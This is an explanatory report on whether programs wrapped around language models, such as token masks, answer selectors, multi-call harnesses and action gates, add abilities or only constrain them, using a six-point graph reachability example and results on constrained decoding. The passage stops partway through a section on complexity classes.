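# Whether external controllers can extend what language models do or only constrain it

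## Language models, controllers and the three questions

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People seldom use one without other software around it. In this report, a *controller* is any program outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training) that chooses the model's inputs, filters or selects its outputs, combines several calls to it, or decides which commands in its output to run. A controller can be ten lines of code that force an answer into a fixed format, or a coding agent that works through a repository for hours. Engineers write controllers for two reasons that are not obviously compatible: to help the model accomplish more and to keep it from doing harm.

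### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Guidance's *llg go brrr*, a technical account of a library for controlling model output, gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and shows a 39-byte snippet of structured data that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits into 12 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A few lines of separate code then draw one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, append it to the text, and return the longer text to the network. This repeats until the code draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

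The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that exact answer appears in 36% of runs. Several kinds of controller exploit this variation between runs. The sampling loop draws each token outside the network, but by convention the plain loop counts as part of "the model alone", and a controller is whatever someone adds to it.

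The network can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is its *context window*. *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes a window of a few thousand tokens. Windows are much larger now, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, still lists the finite window among the models' main limitations, along with weak persistent memory. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token. Since the weights stay fixed while the model writes, unfinished work can be kept only in the window, unless a program stores it elsewhere.

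The example used throughout is a small problem on a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows. The graph has the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→F, and the problem is to determine whether F can be reached from A by following the arrows. It can, through B and D. The branch through C stops at E.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) contains two forms of prompt for this kind of question. Both give a list of edges, a source and a target. In one form the model fills in only a true-or-false field, so it has to work out the answer within the computation that produces a token or two. The other form adds a free-text field before the true-or-false field and tells the model to think step by step. The model can then write that A leads to B and C, that B leads to D, and that D leads to F, and each line becomes input for the next. Written intermediate reasoning of this kind is called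 a *chain of thought*, and it can improve accuracy substantially. Schlag and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions that each need several facts to OPT-175B, a model not trained to follow instructions. It got 50.33% right when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 60.11% with a chain of thought.

People and current models can solve a graph of six points without help, but an example this small lets a reader check every step by hand. The problem gets harder with size. On the reachability counting questions of *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark built from real-world graphs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73% (on a smaller number of questions), both with their reasoning effort set low. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) treats the same problem as a simplified picture of reasoning in general, where points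 are states of a partly finished argument and arrows are the valid next steps. The picture is a good one because checking a single step is much simpler than working out whether a series of steps leads to the goal. In the six-point graph, checking whether an arrow leads from B to D takes one lookup in a table of 36 entries, one for each ordered pair of points, with arrows in five of them. Whether F can be reached from A depends on how the results of many such lookups connect.

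### Four kinds of intervention

Papers on agents call the larger controllers *harnesses* or *scaffolds* interchangeably. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model and traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers have long used the word in another sense, for the software that runs a test suite. Gai and colleagues give the simplest definition: a harness is any algorithm that can call the model as an oracle, which means sending it a question and receiving an answer without looking inside it. They write M for the model, 𝒜 for the harness and 𝒜[M] for the two together. The *system* is this combination plus any tools it has.

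Controllers can intervene at four places.

**Masking** happens inside the sampling loop. Before each draw, the controller sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, and the sampler draws from the remaining tokens. For the question about F, a mask could allow only "yes" and "no", which would force an answer from a model that would otherwise produce other text, but the mask contains no information about which answer is correct.

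**Selecting** happens after the model has finished writing. The controller collects several complete answers and returns one of them, often using a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. Here the controller would ask for a path from A to F and keep only one whose steps are all in the list of edges. A→C→D→F fails because no arrow leads from C to D, and A→B→D→F passes.

**Combining calls** means that the controller uses the model many times and keeps a record between the calls. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, gives a definition precise enough to program from. A harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T, and works on a stored state s:

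- C turns the current state into a context c, which is the text the model will see.
- The model responds to c with an output a, drawn from its usual probabilities.
- U takes s and a, does whatever the output calls for (running a tool such as a calculator or a web search, checking the output, summarising old material), and returns an observation and a new state.
- T looks at the state and decides whether to stop or go round again.

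In the graph example, s would be a list of the points reached so far. The controller would query the model about one arrow at a time, and a standard search needs nothing more to answer the whole question.

**Gating** concerns actions. When a model writes a command to delete a file, the file remains until the command is executed. Guo and colleagues insist on this difference between a proposed and an executed action because it lets software validate, reject or repair the proposal first. A *gate* is a controller that allows a proposed action, blocks it or replaces it with another. Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot along the arrows. A gate could refuse a move from C to D because no road connects them. It could also refuse every move into D because D is private land, but then the robot could no longer reach F, since the only path to F goes through D.

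Real controllers mix these four kinds. A coding agent typically runs a combination loop, with a mask that keeps its tool calls well-formed and a gate in front of commands that could do damage. The distinction still matters because each kind affects something different: a mask changes the probabilities, selection changes which finished text survives, combination changes what the model reads, and a gate changes what happens in the world.

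### What one interface allows

Emre Kıcıman and Michał Moskal of Microsoft Research announced a general-purpose way of writing controllers on 7 February 2024. Microsoft Research's *AI Controller Interface*, or AICI, gives a user's program access to the sampling loop itself, where most commercial services accept a prompt and return a finished text. The server calls the program at three moments for each token:

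| Moment | What the controller may do |
|---|---|
| Before the token | stop, suspend, continue, or fork the text into several parallel versions |
| While the network computes | forbid tokens or shift their probabilities, backtrack to an earlier point, or insert a run of fixed tokens without sampling them |
| After the token | update its own records in the light of the token drawn |

The announcement gives the example of asking a model for the product of 122.3 and 140.4. The controller inserts the question as fixed text, then masks every token that would break a pattern allowing a whole number or digits around a decimal point, so the response will look like a number. Microsoft Research describes the outcome as a numeric solution to the problem, which overstates what the pattern guarantees. The correct product is 17,170.92, but the pattern would also allow 5, or even a decimal point with no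 digits.

A second example in the code repository for Microsoft Research's *Artificial Intelligence Controller Interface (AICI)* shows how much of a text a controller can write by itself. The prompt asks for the most popular types of vehicles without specifying a number or format. The controller writes "1.", lets the model continue to the end of the line, writes "2.", and so on up to five. In the run printed there, the model supplied cars, motorcycles, bicycles, trucks and boats. According to the log, 16 tokens were sampled from the model and the controller inserted 37. The controller guaranteed a numbered list of five items but left the model to decide which vehicles were the most popular.

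AICI can mask, and with forking and backtracking it can also select among alternatives and combine several strands of text. It does not gate actions. Its controllers run in a sandbox without access to files or the network, so another program has to carry out any action on the outside world, and the gate has to be in that program.

Speed determines how much of this is practical. The mask adds almost no delay because the controller computes it on the ordinary processor while the graphics processor runs the network. A step of generation takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, and Microsoft Research needed about 0.3 milliseconds to find the permitted tokens for a simple pattern and 2 for the grammar of the C language. The calls before and after the token can't overlap with the network's work in this way. In the discussion under AaronFriel's *Refactor AICI to use WebAssembly Component Model*, a proposed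 rewrite, a developer of the project explained that the graphics processor sits idle while these calls run, which delays every other user's text in the same batch, and announced a plan to drop both and keep only the middle one. AICI remained a prototype. Microsoft Research now directs people who only want masking to a successor, LLGuidance. According to Guidance, OpenAI had adopted that library by May 2025 for Structured Outputs, the feature that makes a model's answer follow a format the customer specifies.

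### A model inside a program

The broader idea of a program that controls a language model and uses it as one component is older than AICI. It became a named general method in May 2023, when Schlag and colleagues described "LLM programs". They acknowledge forerunners from the year before. Dohan and colleagues had treated chains of model calls as probabilistic programs, and Creswell and Shanahan had fed a model's answers into its later prompts, which they called "algorithmic prompting". Schlag and colleagues focused on where the task's state is kept. A model that uses a calculator partway through its text still has to keep track of the whole task in its context window. In an LLM program, the surrounding code keeps track of the task, and each call to the model contains only what the current step needs.

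Their example program answers questions from a set of paragraphs too long for the model's context window. It first picks out the relevant paragraphs. Then it builds chains of reasoning one step at a time, giving the model a different paragraph for each step and always extending the chain that currently ranks highest. The program never shows the model the whole set of paragraphs or the list of chains still open.

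For the first of these stages, Schlag and colleagues initially asked OPT-175B whether a given paragraph was relevant to a given question. It was right 53.33% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They then had the program place each of 100 paragraphs before the question in turn, read off the probability the model assigned to the question's wording, and rank the paragraphs by that probability. The right paragraph came first 79% of the time, against 1% for a random ranking. The model's weights had not changed. The controller got the useful information from the model's probabilities, which the model itself cannot read.

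### Three questions

Schlag and colleagues hold that the wrapper can expand what the system can do. They also recommend it as a simple and effective safety mechanism, because a program can filter out unwanted responses before anyone sees them. Together, these claims raise three questions.

1. *Do controllers add abilities?* The paragraph ranking shows why this is hard to answer. One can call it a new ability of the system, or one can call it *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The answer may differ for M and for 𝒜[M], and people who disagree about controllers are sometimes talking about different ones of the two.
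2. *Which kinds of correctness cannot be written as a check that a program can run?* To check a path from A to F, a program compares each step with the list of edges. There is no such list for whether a summary is fair, or whether the person who asked for a route to F would still want it on learning that it crosses private land. For those a controller has to rely on a *judge*, a fallible classifier that is often another language model.
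3. *How far do controllers protect against harmful actions?* A gate can err in two directions. It can let a violating action through, which is a *miss*, or stop a compliant one, which is a *false block*. It also does nothing about actions that never pass through it.

The third question depends on the first, because a layer that can add abilities changes the risk of the system it is supposed to restrain. Suppose that the points of the graph are computers in a company's network, that an arrow means "someone who controls this machine can get into that one", and that F holds the payroll. A model that gets lost in long chains of arrows is a limited threat to F. If the model runs in a loop that records which machines it has already reached, the threat grows, even though the weights are the same and any safety test of the model alone would give the same result.

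Engineers also don't usually build the restraining parts of a harness separately from the rest. Guo and colleagues propose a breakdown in which one component, verification and governance, contains the permission gates and sandbox rules as well as the tests, rollbacks and retries that help an agent finish a task after a failed attempt. A company that installs this component for its gates also gets the retries. Whether the resulting system is safer than the bare model depends on how much each part restrains or helps the agent.

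## What counts as a new ability, and whose ability it is

People who disagree about whether a harness gives a model new abilities often mean different things by "new ability". The term has at least four senses, and a controller can add a new ability in any one sense without adding one in the other three.

### Four senses of "new ability"

In the strictest sense, a new ability means producing an output that the model could not produce at all on its own. This covers almost nothing. The softmax, the function that usually turns a network's scores into probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any text within the length limit has some chance of appearing. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) with an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and draws every token at random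 from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM could in principle write anything that a language model writes, but it has almost no real abilities.

Researchers therefore replace "impossible" with "very improbable" and choose a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, counts a task as out of reach if the model's chance of success is below about 0.023. That number comes from a statistical rule of thumb: if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably no higher than 3/128. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) puts the threshold between 0.01 and 0.001. A task that a model solves once in 200 attempts is out of reach by the first standard but can be within reach by the second, so a claim that a controller made something possible may depend on the choice of threshold.

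New output in this sense can also be worthless. A controller that adds a random 40-digit serial number to every answer produces text that the model had practically no chance of writing, but the system solves no new problems.

More often people mean a higher success rate with the same amount of computation. Suppose we ask a model whether F can be reached from A in the six-point graph and allow it a single token. The model puts 60% of its probability on "yes", which is correct, 10% on "no" and 30% on tokens that don't answer the question. A mask that allows only "yes" and "no" and keeps their relative probabilities raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to about 86%. Both words were already likely without the mask, the graph is no bigger, and the controller has no information about it.

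The words "fixed budget" matter because repetition raises almost any success rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, four attempts produce at least one right answer 76% of the time, but they take four times the computation, and something still has to recognise the right answer.

Averages over many tasks also hide how consistently a model solves each one. A model that attempts ten tasks four times each and succeeds on 24 of the 40 attempts may have solved six tasks every time and the other four never, or it may have solved nine tasks some of the time and none every time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates such cases by reporting a floor, the share of tasks solved on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share solved at least once. The floor and ceiling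 are both 60% in the first case, and 0% and 90% in the second. A controller that raises only the floor makes a system more reliable on tasks it could already solve, while one that raises the ceiling lets it solve new tasks.

A new ability can also mean handling harder classes of problems or longer inputs. For example, if a company wants to know how many of 10,000 letters ask for a refund, the letters together may be far too long for the model's context window. A loop can give the model one letter at a time and add up the answers. The model is no better at reading a letter than before, and it could have written the correct total by luck, but the system can now handle an input that is too long for the model alone.

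The last sense is reach into the world, through tools or information. A mail program that sends the model's letter doesn't change the letter, but it gets the letter to a recipient. Information is harder to classify, because it usually raises the success rate as well. Schlag and colleagues give the example of a shop's website. A model trained before a branch opened lacks that branch's opening hours, and a controller supplies them by putting the right page into the prompt.

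### The argument that controllers only constrain

One can argue that a controller can only narrow what the model already does, because every token in the output comes from the model. The controller only deletes tokens or picks among finished texts, and on this argument neither creates anything.

The argument is right that a mask or filter working on one fixed prompt produces no new output, because the model already had some chance of writing any text that gets through. But each of the argument's three premises fails as a claim about controllers in general.

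Some tokens come from the controller rather than the model. In Microsoft Research's list of vehicles, the controller wrote most of the tokens, mainly formatting, but controllers can also write substantive content. *Language hooks* (de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the model writes one sentence at a time, and small programs may change the text between sentences. One program checks arithmetic by having a language model extract the calculations from the latest sentence and recomputing them with a symbolic algebra package. If the model got one wrong, the program writes in the correct result and deletes whatever reasoning followed the error. The model then continues from a number it did not produce. On a set of school problems with artificially large numbers, the system answered 52.2% correctly, against 44.2% for the same model with a chain of thought and no tools.

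Controllers also do more than delete and pick. A program that writes the next prompt changes the question, and so changes the model's probabilities. A model that can't say whether F is reachable from A may still be able to say whether an arrow leads from D to F, and a controller that has recorded how to reach D needs only that answer. The claim that "the controller only narrows" would no longer rule anything out if choosing a prompt counted as picking from the set of all possible prompts, as a defender of the argument could reply. Everything that some prompt could draw out of a model would then count as already there, including anything the model could be told to copy. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, the user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without doing any addition.

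The third premise, that deleting and picking create nothing, sounds like common sense. UNIFORM shows what is wrong with it. Put a program behind UNIFORM that checks proofs and discards every text that isn't a valid proof of a given theorem. With enough time this system proves the theorem. Every token came from UNIFORM and the controller only picked, yet nobody would say that the checker had merely constrained an ability that UNIFORM had all along. (The time would be absurd. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one particular text of twelve tokens turns up about once in 10^54 attempts.)

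A checker that singles out one right answer among 1,024 equally likely candidates supplies ten bits of information, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item in 1,024. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the effect of supplying information before a search instead. A program that looks for a particular string of n bits by testing candidates in order can take 2^n tests, and each bit it is given beforehand halves that number. For ten bits, that is 1,024 tests without help and 128 with three bits known. A controller can therefore supply knowledge as a hint that shortens the search or as a check that decides which result counts, and if the model doesn't have that knowledge, the controller has added it.

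### The argument that controllers add abilities

A system with a controller often solves problems that the model alone fails. This is the argument for saying that the controller has added an ability, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly. A better-worded question can also turn failure into success, and few people would say that wording a question well gives a model a new ability. It is more informative to replace one part of the system at a time and see which problems it still solves.

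If removing the controller lowers performance, the controller was necessary for that task at that budget. But the drop doesn't show whether the controller supplied the ability or brought out one the model already had. Taking away a person's reading glasses can also make them read worse, even though the glasses didn't supply the ability to read.

Replacing the model with a weaker one can help show whether an ability comes from the model or the controller. In the paragraph ranking that Schlag and colleagues built on OPT-175B, replacing the model's probabilities with random numbers makes the ranking worthless, so the useful information was in the model and the controller extracted it. Schlag and colleagues also tried other models on the direct question of whether a paragraph is relevant, where OPT had been close to chance. An early InstructGPT model got 55.67% right, and Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter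 model trained on a wide range of tasks, got 61.60%, about eight points better than OPT. Changing the model helped a little, but changing how the program read the model's output helped much more, as far as a yes-or-no question about one paragraph can be compared with a choice among a hundred.

The result is different for the mail program. With a weaker model, the letters get worse, but the program still sends them. The ability to act in the outside world belongs to the controller, however capable the model is.

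**Gai and colleagues replace the model with a lookup table** in their theoretical treatment of graph search. The table only records whether an arrow leads from one point to another. In the six-point graph, the harness starts a list with A, reads A's row of the table, and adds B and C. It adds D from B's row, E from C's row, and F from D's row, then stops and reports that F is reachable. It has read four rows, or 24 of the 36 entries. The same procedure works on every finite graph without a language model, so the ability to connect the steps belongs entirely to the controller, or to the person who wrote it. Gai and colleagues also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a network of fixed depth can't do the same for all graphs in a single pass.

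This swap works only because somebody can write the table. If the points are stages of a half-finished legal argument and the arrows are the moves that a competent lawyer would accept, nobody can write one, and the system depends on the model to judge each move accurately. A model that is right about nine moves in ten, with independent errors, gets all three moves of a path like A→B→D→F right in only 73% of runs. In such a system the controller does the search and the model judges each step, and the system can do little without both.

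### Where the model ends and the system begins

These tests assign credit to parts, which assumes agreement on where the parts begin and end. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this assumption explicit by defining a system boundary, a decision about what to include in the system being evaluated. If the boundary encloses the whole workflow, a prompt that the controller writes halfway through is a product of the system's own computation, and writing it counts as the system's work. If the boundary encloses only the model, the same prompt is outside input, and the controller's work doesn't count. A user's hint is outside input in both cases.

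When the harness prompts the model about the arrow from D to F, it gives the model help that comes from within the system. The system can therefore decide whether F is reachable without outside help, even though the model can't.

Sunehag also ties ability to resources, so that a system knows how to solve a task if it can produce a solution within a given amount of work and a given allowance of outside information. The system's *grasp* of the task is the levels of performance it can reach at each work budget, with that allowance fixed. A system with a poor grasp may still succeed by *grind*, which means doing a lot of work. Sunehag keeps the boundary of the system fixed in every comparison, which is a useful corrective to the way people often report results from harnesses. They may credit the model with the whole system's success but count only the tokens of the final answer, leaving out the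 rest of the system's work.

Where to draw the boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convenience. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the network's core function and count everything around it, including the code that draws tokens, as background conditions. This report uses a slightly broader definition that includes the plain sampling loop in the model. Harding and Sharadin regard the choice as largely conventional and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that whatever stays the same in all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of it. They add that scaffolding can become so complex that it is better to speak of a new model.

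The boundary also matters for restraint. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output of a certain kind. The model and filter together can't produce such output, but the model keeps the general ability, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile. Anyone who runs the weights without the filter can use that ability.

### Elicitation or extension

De Mijolla and colleagues compared elicitation with adding outside information. They ran GPT-3.5 on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and collected those it declined to answer. One program detected these refusals and prompted the model to make its best guess. On the questions it then answered, the model scored 29.8 out of 100 on one set and 26.0 on another for word overlap with the correct answers. Those points come from elicitation, because the program supplied no facts.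 When a second program also searched Wikipedia and revised sentences using what it found, the scores on the same questions rose to 45.0 and 52.2, and the facts behind that rise came from outside the model's weights.

Most controllers are harder to classify, so it helps to define what it means for a model to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at X. They call producing such output "trying" for short, but their account doesn't depend on whether a model really tries. They suggest a behavioural test for trying. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but keep it if the request is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. The model that was told to output 57 fails this test because it still outputs 57 when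 the numbers change. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the same definition and adds an older distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it successfully. Elicitation improves performance without changing competence.

Even if a harness counts as one of the definition's "some background conditions", the test for what an output is directed at keeps the definition from crediting the model with everything the harness achieves, at least in the graph example. Removing the arrow from D to F makes F unreachable, but it doesn't change the model's answer about the arrow from A to B, nor should it. The model's outputs track single arrows and not whether F can be reached, so the model has the ability to check arrows, and only the system has the ability to decide reachability.

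Other definitions fit the elicitation view better. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two. Under the first, a model has a capability over a specified set of inputs if it behaves correctly on them. Under the second, it has the capability if some part of the network can carry out the computation, even if that part is never active. A controller that activates a dormant part of the network therefore adds no capability under the second definition, however much the behaviour changes. But even this definition doesn't cover the graph search, where a table with almost no internal computation does just as well.

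In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) answer this by arguing that current frontier models are severely underused because people combine individual calls to them badly. Models do poorly on inputs unlike those they were trained on, such as very long ones. But a large, unfamiliar task can often be split into pieces that each look familiar, and models have learned to do the splitting. A model can therefore write the plan, or the code for the loop that calls it again on each piece. If it does, the model deserves the credit for the search. The lookup table could replace the model in the graph example only because a person had already written the search, which a table can't do.

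This seems right about authorship, but the program still needs a controller to run it and store its list of visited points. A model that writes a correct search but has nothing to run it on must work through every step in its own context window.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence also supports elicitation less than they suggest. They put Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, into a harness that lets it write code with further calls to itself, and asked it to find eight hidden items in texts of a million tokens. It solved almost none of the tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on texts of 32,000 tokens with one hidden item, and it solved all of the original, harder tasks. Because the model learned only from its own attempts, they conclude that it could probably already generate the right way of splitting the task. That is plausible, as this kind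 of training can only reward what a model sometimes does. But the harness stayed the same, and the score rose only after training changed the model's weights. Harding and Sharadin would count the trained model as a different model, while allowing that an ability which appears after very little training was probably there before. Zhang and colleagues do not give the amount of training in their post.

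Schlag and colleagues agree with much of this, in particular that each step should be one the model can already do well enough. They draw the opposite conclusion because they attribute the result to the system. They argue that learning a procedure from examples is different from running it. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models of up to 64 billion parameters to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and accuracy dropped sharply on strings only slightly longer or shorter than those in training. A Python loop does not have this problem. They acknowledge that the programmer has to understand the procedure beforehand and that the model then has to follow it, even where another approach would be better.

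If a controller only brings out what the weights already contain, a network of the same size should be able to learn to do without it. Gai and colleagues tested this by training tiny networks of 0.68 million parameters on bracket matching and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and adding harnesses that backtracked or searched. They then trained other networks on records of what the harnessed ones had done. Networks of the same size stayed well below the harnessed system, and more records, longer training and other formats did not close the gap. Larger networks caught up and eventually did better, so the records were learnable. The pattern was the same for a pretrained model on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a harness that made 85 calls. The same model trained on the harness's records levelled off near 36%, but a model of 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

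This is the best evidence that some harnesses extend a model, but it limits what "extend" can mean. At least on problems like those in training, a network of the original size did learn to work without a simpler harness that only deleted a few tokens after an error and tried again. In modular arithmetic, a network with room for a longer chain of thought matched a harnessed network with a shorter one. The same controller may therefore extend a small model but only elicit abilities a large one already has.

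## Restricting which tokens the model may produce

A mask removes some tokens before each draw. It makes no extra calls, keeps no memory and runs no tools, so it looks the least able of all controllers to extend a model. Researchers call the technique *constrained decoding*, decoding being another name for the sampling loop. They disagree about how it affects the quality of answers. One group has proved that it can reduce the range of problems a model can solve, and another has proved that it doesn't hurt. Both proofs are valid, and they don't conflict because they keep different things fixed.

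### From a rule to a list of allowed tokens

The rule usually takes the form of a grammar, a finite set of instructions for building valid texts. In a grammar for sums, for example, a sum could be defined as either a number or a number followed by a plus sign and another sum. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a procedure in which a parser takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The controller sets the probability of every other token to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one, and lets the sampler draw. After "12+", the grammar for sums allows a digit but not a second plus sign or the end of the text.

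An ordinary compiler can't supply this list because it checks finished programs, and an unfinished program is almost always invalid. The controller instead needs to test whether the text so far could be the beginning of a valid text. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a test for a large part of TypeScript, a programming language that assigns a type to every value, such as "number" or "string of characters". Its compiler rejects a program that uses a number where the language requires a string.

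In the main example, a model has written a function as far as `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. A grammar would allow a comma here, and CodeLlama 34B did continue with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The type-aware test searches the operations that TypeScript offers on a number for a series that ends in a string. It finds `.toString()`, so the controller blocks the comma and allows the dot, and the model completes the call correctly. A grammar would have caught few of the errors in these experiments, since about 94% of the compilation errors came from types and 6% from syntax.

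Computing a full mask means testing every token in the vocabulary. Mündler and colleagues let the model draw a token and test only that one. If the token fails, the controller sets its probability to zero and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as a full mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they used, the first draw passed in 99.4% of cases. When they tried computing full masks instead, every task exceeded a five-minute limit.

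### The probability of a whole answer

Suppose a model is answering a question with a single token. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30, one wrong answer 0.30, and tokens that the rule forbids 0.40. The mask removes the forbidden tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.60. The correct and wrong answers both rise to 0.50, because the rule does not distinguish between them.

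For longer answers the division happens at every step. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the probability of a complete allowed answer Y as

P_mask(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Here P(Y) is the probability of answer Y without the mask, T is the number of tokens in Y, and Z_t is the total probability of all allowed tokens at step t, given the first t − 1 tokens of Y. An answer that breaks the rule gets probability zero. If the correct answer above had two tokens, with Z_1 = 0.75 and Z_2 = 0.80, the product would again be 0.60 and the answer's probability would again rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

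No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of an allowed answer. Nguyen and colleagues base their proof that masking does not hurt on this fact. The correct answer becomes more probable whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have drawn at some step in writing that answer. A similar result holds if the sampler always takes the most probable token. If the unmasked model would have written an allowed answer, it writes the same answer under the mask, because each token was already the top choice and remains so.

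The proof assumes that the prompt stays the same, that the model has already written any reasoning that comes before the answer, and that the rule allows the correct answer. Most disagreement about constrained decoding comes from cases where one of these assumptions fails.

### Information in the mask

The formula also shows how much a mask can achieve, given that P(Y) is never quite zero for the correct answer. The narrower the mask, the smaller the product of the Zs. If the mask allows only the correct answer, the product equals P(Y) and the system gives that answer every time. Nguyen and colleagues include this extreme case in their analysis and call it the "oracle constraint". It would work just as well on UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws tokens at random.

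A mask can therefore only remove tokens, but this does not limit how often the system can be right. In the graph example, a mask that allows only "yes" makes the system answer correctly that F can be reached from A. The system would still answer "yes" if someone deleted the arrow from D to F, because the person who wrote the mask, not the model, supplied the answer.

The information a mask contributes to a particular answer, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the product of the Zs. The mask that raised an answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 contributed about 0.74 bits. A mask that turns a chance of 1 in 1,024 into certainty contributes 10 bits, as much as the checker in the previous section. Masks used in practice usually contribute few bits, since people seldom know the answer when they write the rule.

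### How rescaling distorts the odds

A mask can also change which of two allowed answers is more likely. Suppose the model begins its answer with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and its continuation satisfies the rule 1% of the time after A but always after B. Without a mask, the model would produce a valid answer beginning with B 10% of the time and one beginning with A only 0.9% of the time. The mask allows both tokens at the first step because either can lead to a valid answer, so the sampler still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then rules out 99% of what the model would have written after A, leaving only valid answers that begin with A.

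Letting the model write complete answers and discarding the invalid ones, which statisticians call *conditioning* on the rule, gives a different result. Valid answers that begin with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all answers, and valid answers that begin with B make up 0.1. A's share of the remaining answers is therefore 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. By the formula, step-by-step masking divides the probability of A's valid answers by 0.01 and that of B's by 1, so valid answers that begin with A, which the unmasked model produces in fewer than one run in 100, appear in nine runs out of ten.

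*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and any string that starts with 0 must contain only zeros. This leaves 17 valid strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Conditioning gives each of them a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

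*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to the controller keeping a beginning even when the most probable texts that start that way are errors. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the goal as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers the same as without the mask. Doing this exactly requires the total probability of all valid continuations after each candidate token, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute. Generating complete answers and discarding the invalid ones achieves the goal without this calculation, but in the example with A and B it takes about nine attempts to get one valid answer.

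This is consistent with the proof that masking does not hurt. If the correct answer begins with B, the mask leaves its probability unchanged. But conditioning would have made it about nine times as likely, and with step-by-step masking all of that gain goes to A instead. The distortion also matters to anyone who tests a model without its mask, because an output that is very rare in those tests can be the masked system's usual output.

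A mismatch between the grammar and the model's vocabulary causes a different distortion. For example, a model may usually write an opening bracket and a quotation mark as one token. If the mask allows only the bracket by itself, the model has to write the same characters as separate tokens, which was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such misalignment can significantly lower accuracy, and proposes a method that enforces the grammar while interfering as little as possible with the model's choice of tokens.

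The problem is worse in diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a mask that treats each position separately has to allow a full stop in both, and the result can be "..". Dang and Ermon's algorithm works for rules that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can check. In each round, it conditions the model's predictions for all positions jointly on the rule. On a test of calling software functions in the right format, Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 63.9% without constraint to 71.5%. The conditioning is exact only within a round, and Dang and Ermon regard exact conditioning of the whole process as intractable.

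### Answers with no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that masking can hurt. The proof uses two complexity classes, collections of problems grouped by the resources needed to solve them.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. A threshold gate receives zeros and ones and outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of that length.

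The class NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, provided that the machine may guess. The answer is "yes" if at least one series of guesses succeeds. Reachability in a graph is a typical example. The machine starts at A and repeatedly guesses an arrow and follows it. It only has to store the current point and the number of steps so far. In the six-point graph, the guesses B, D, F succeed.

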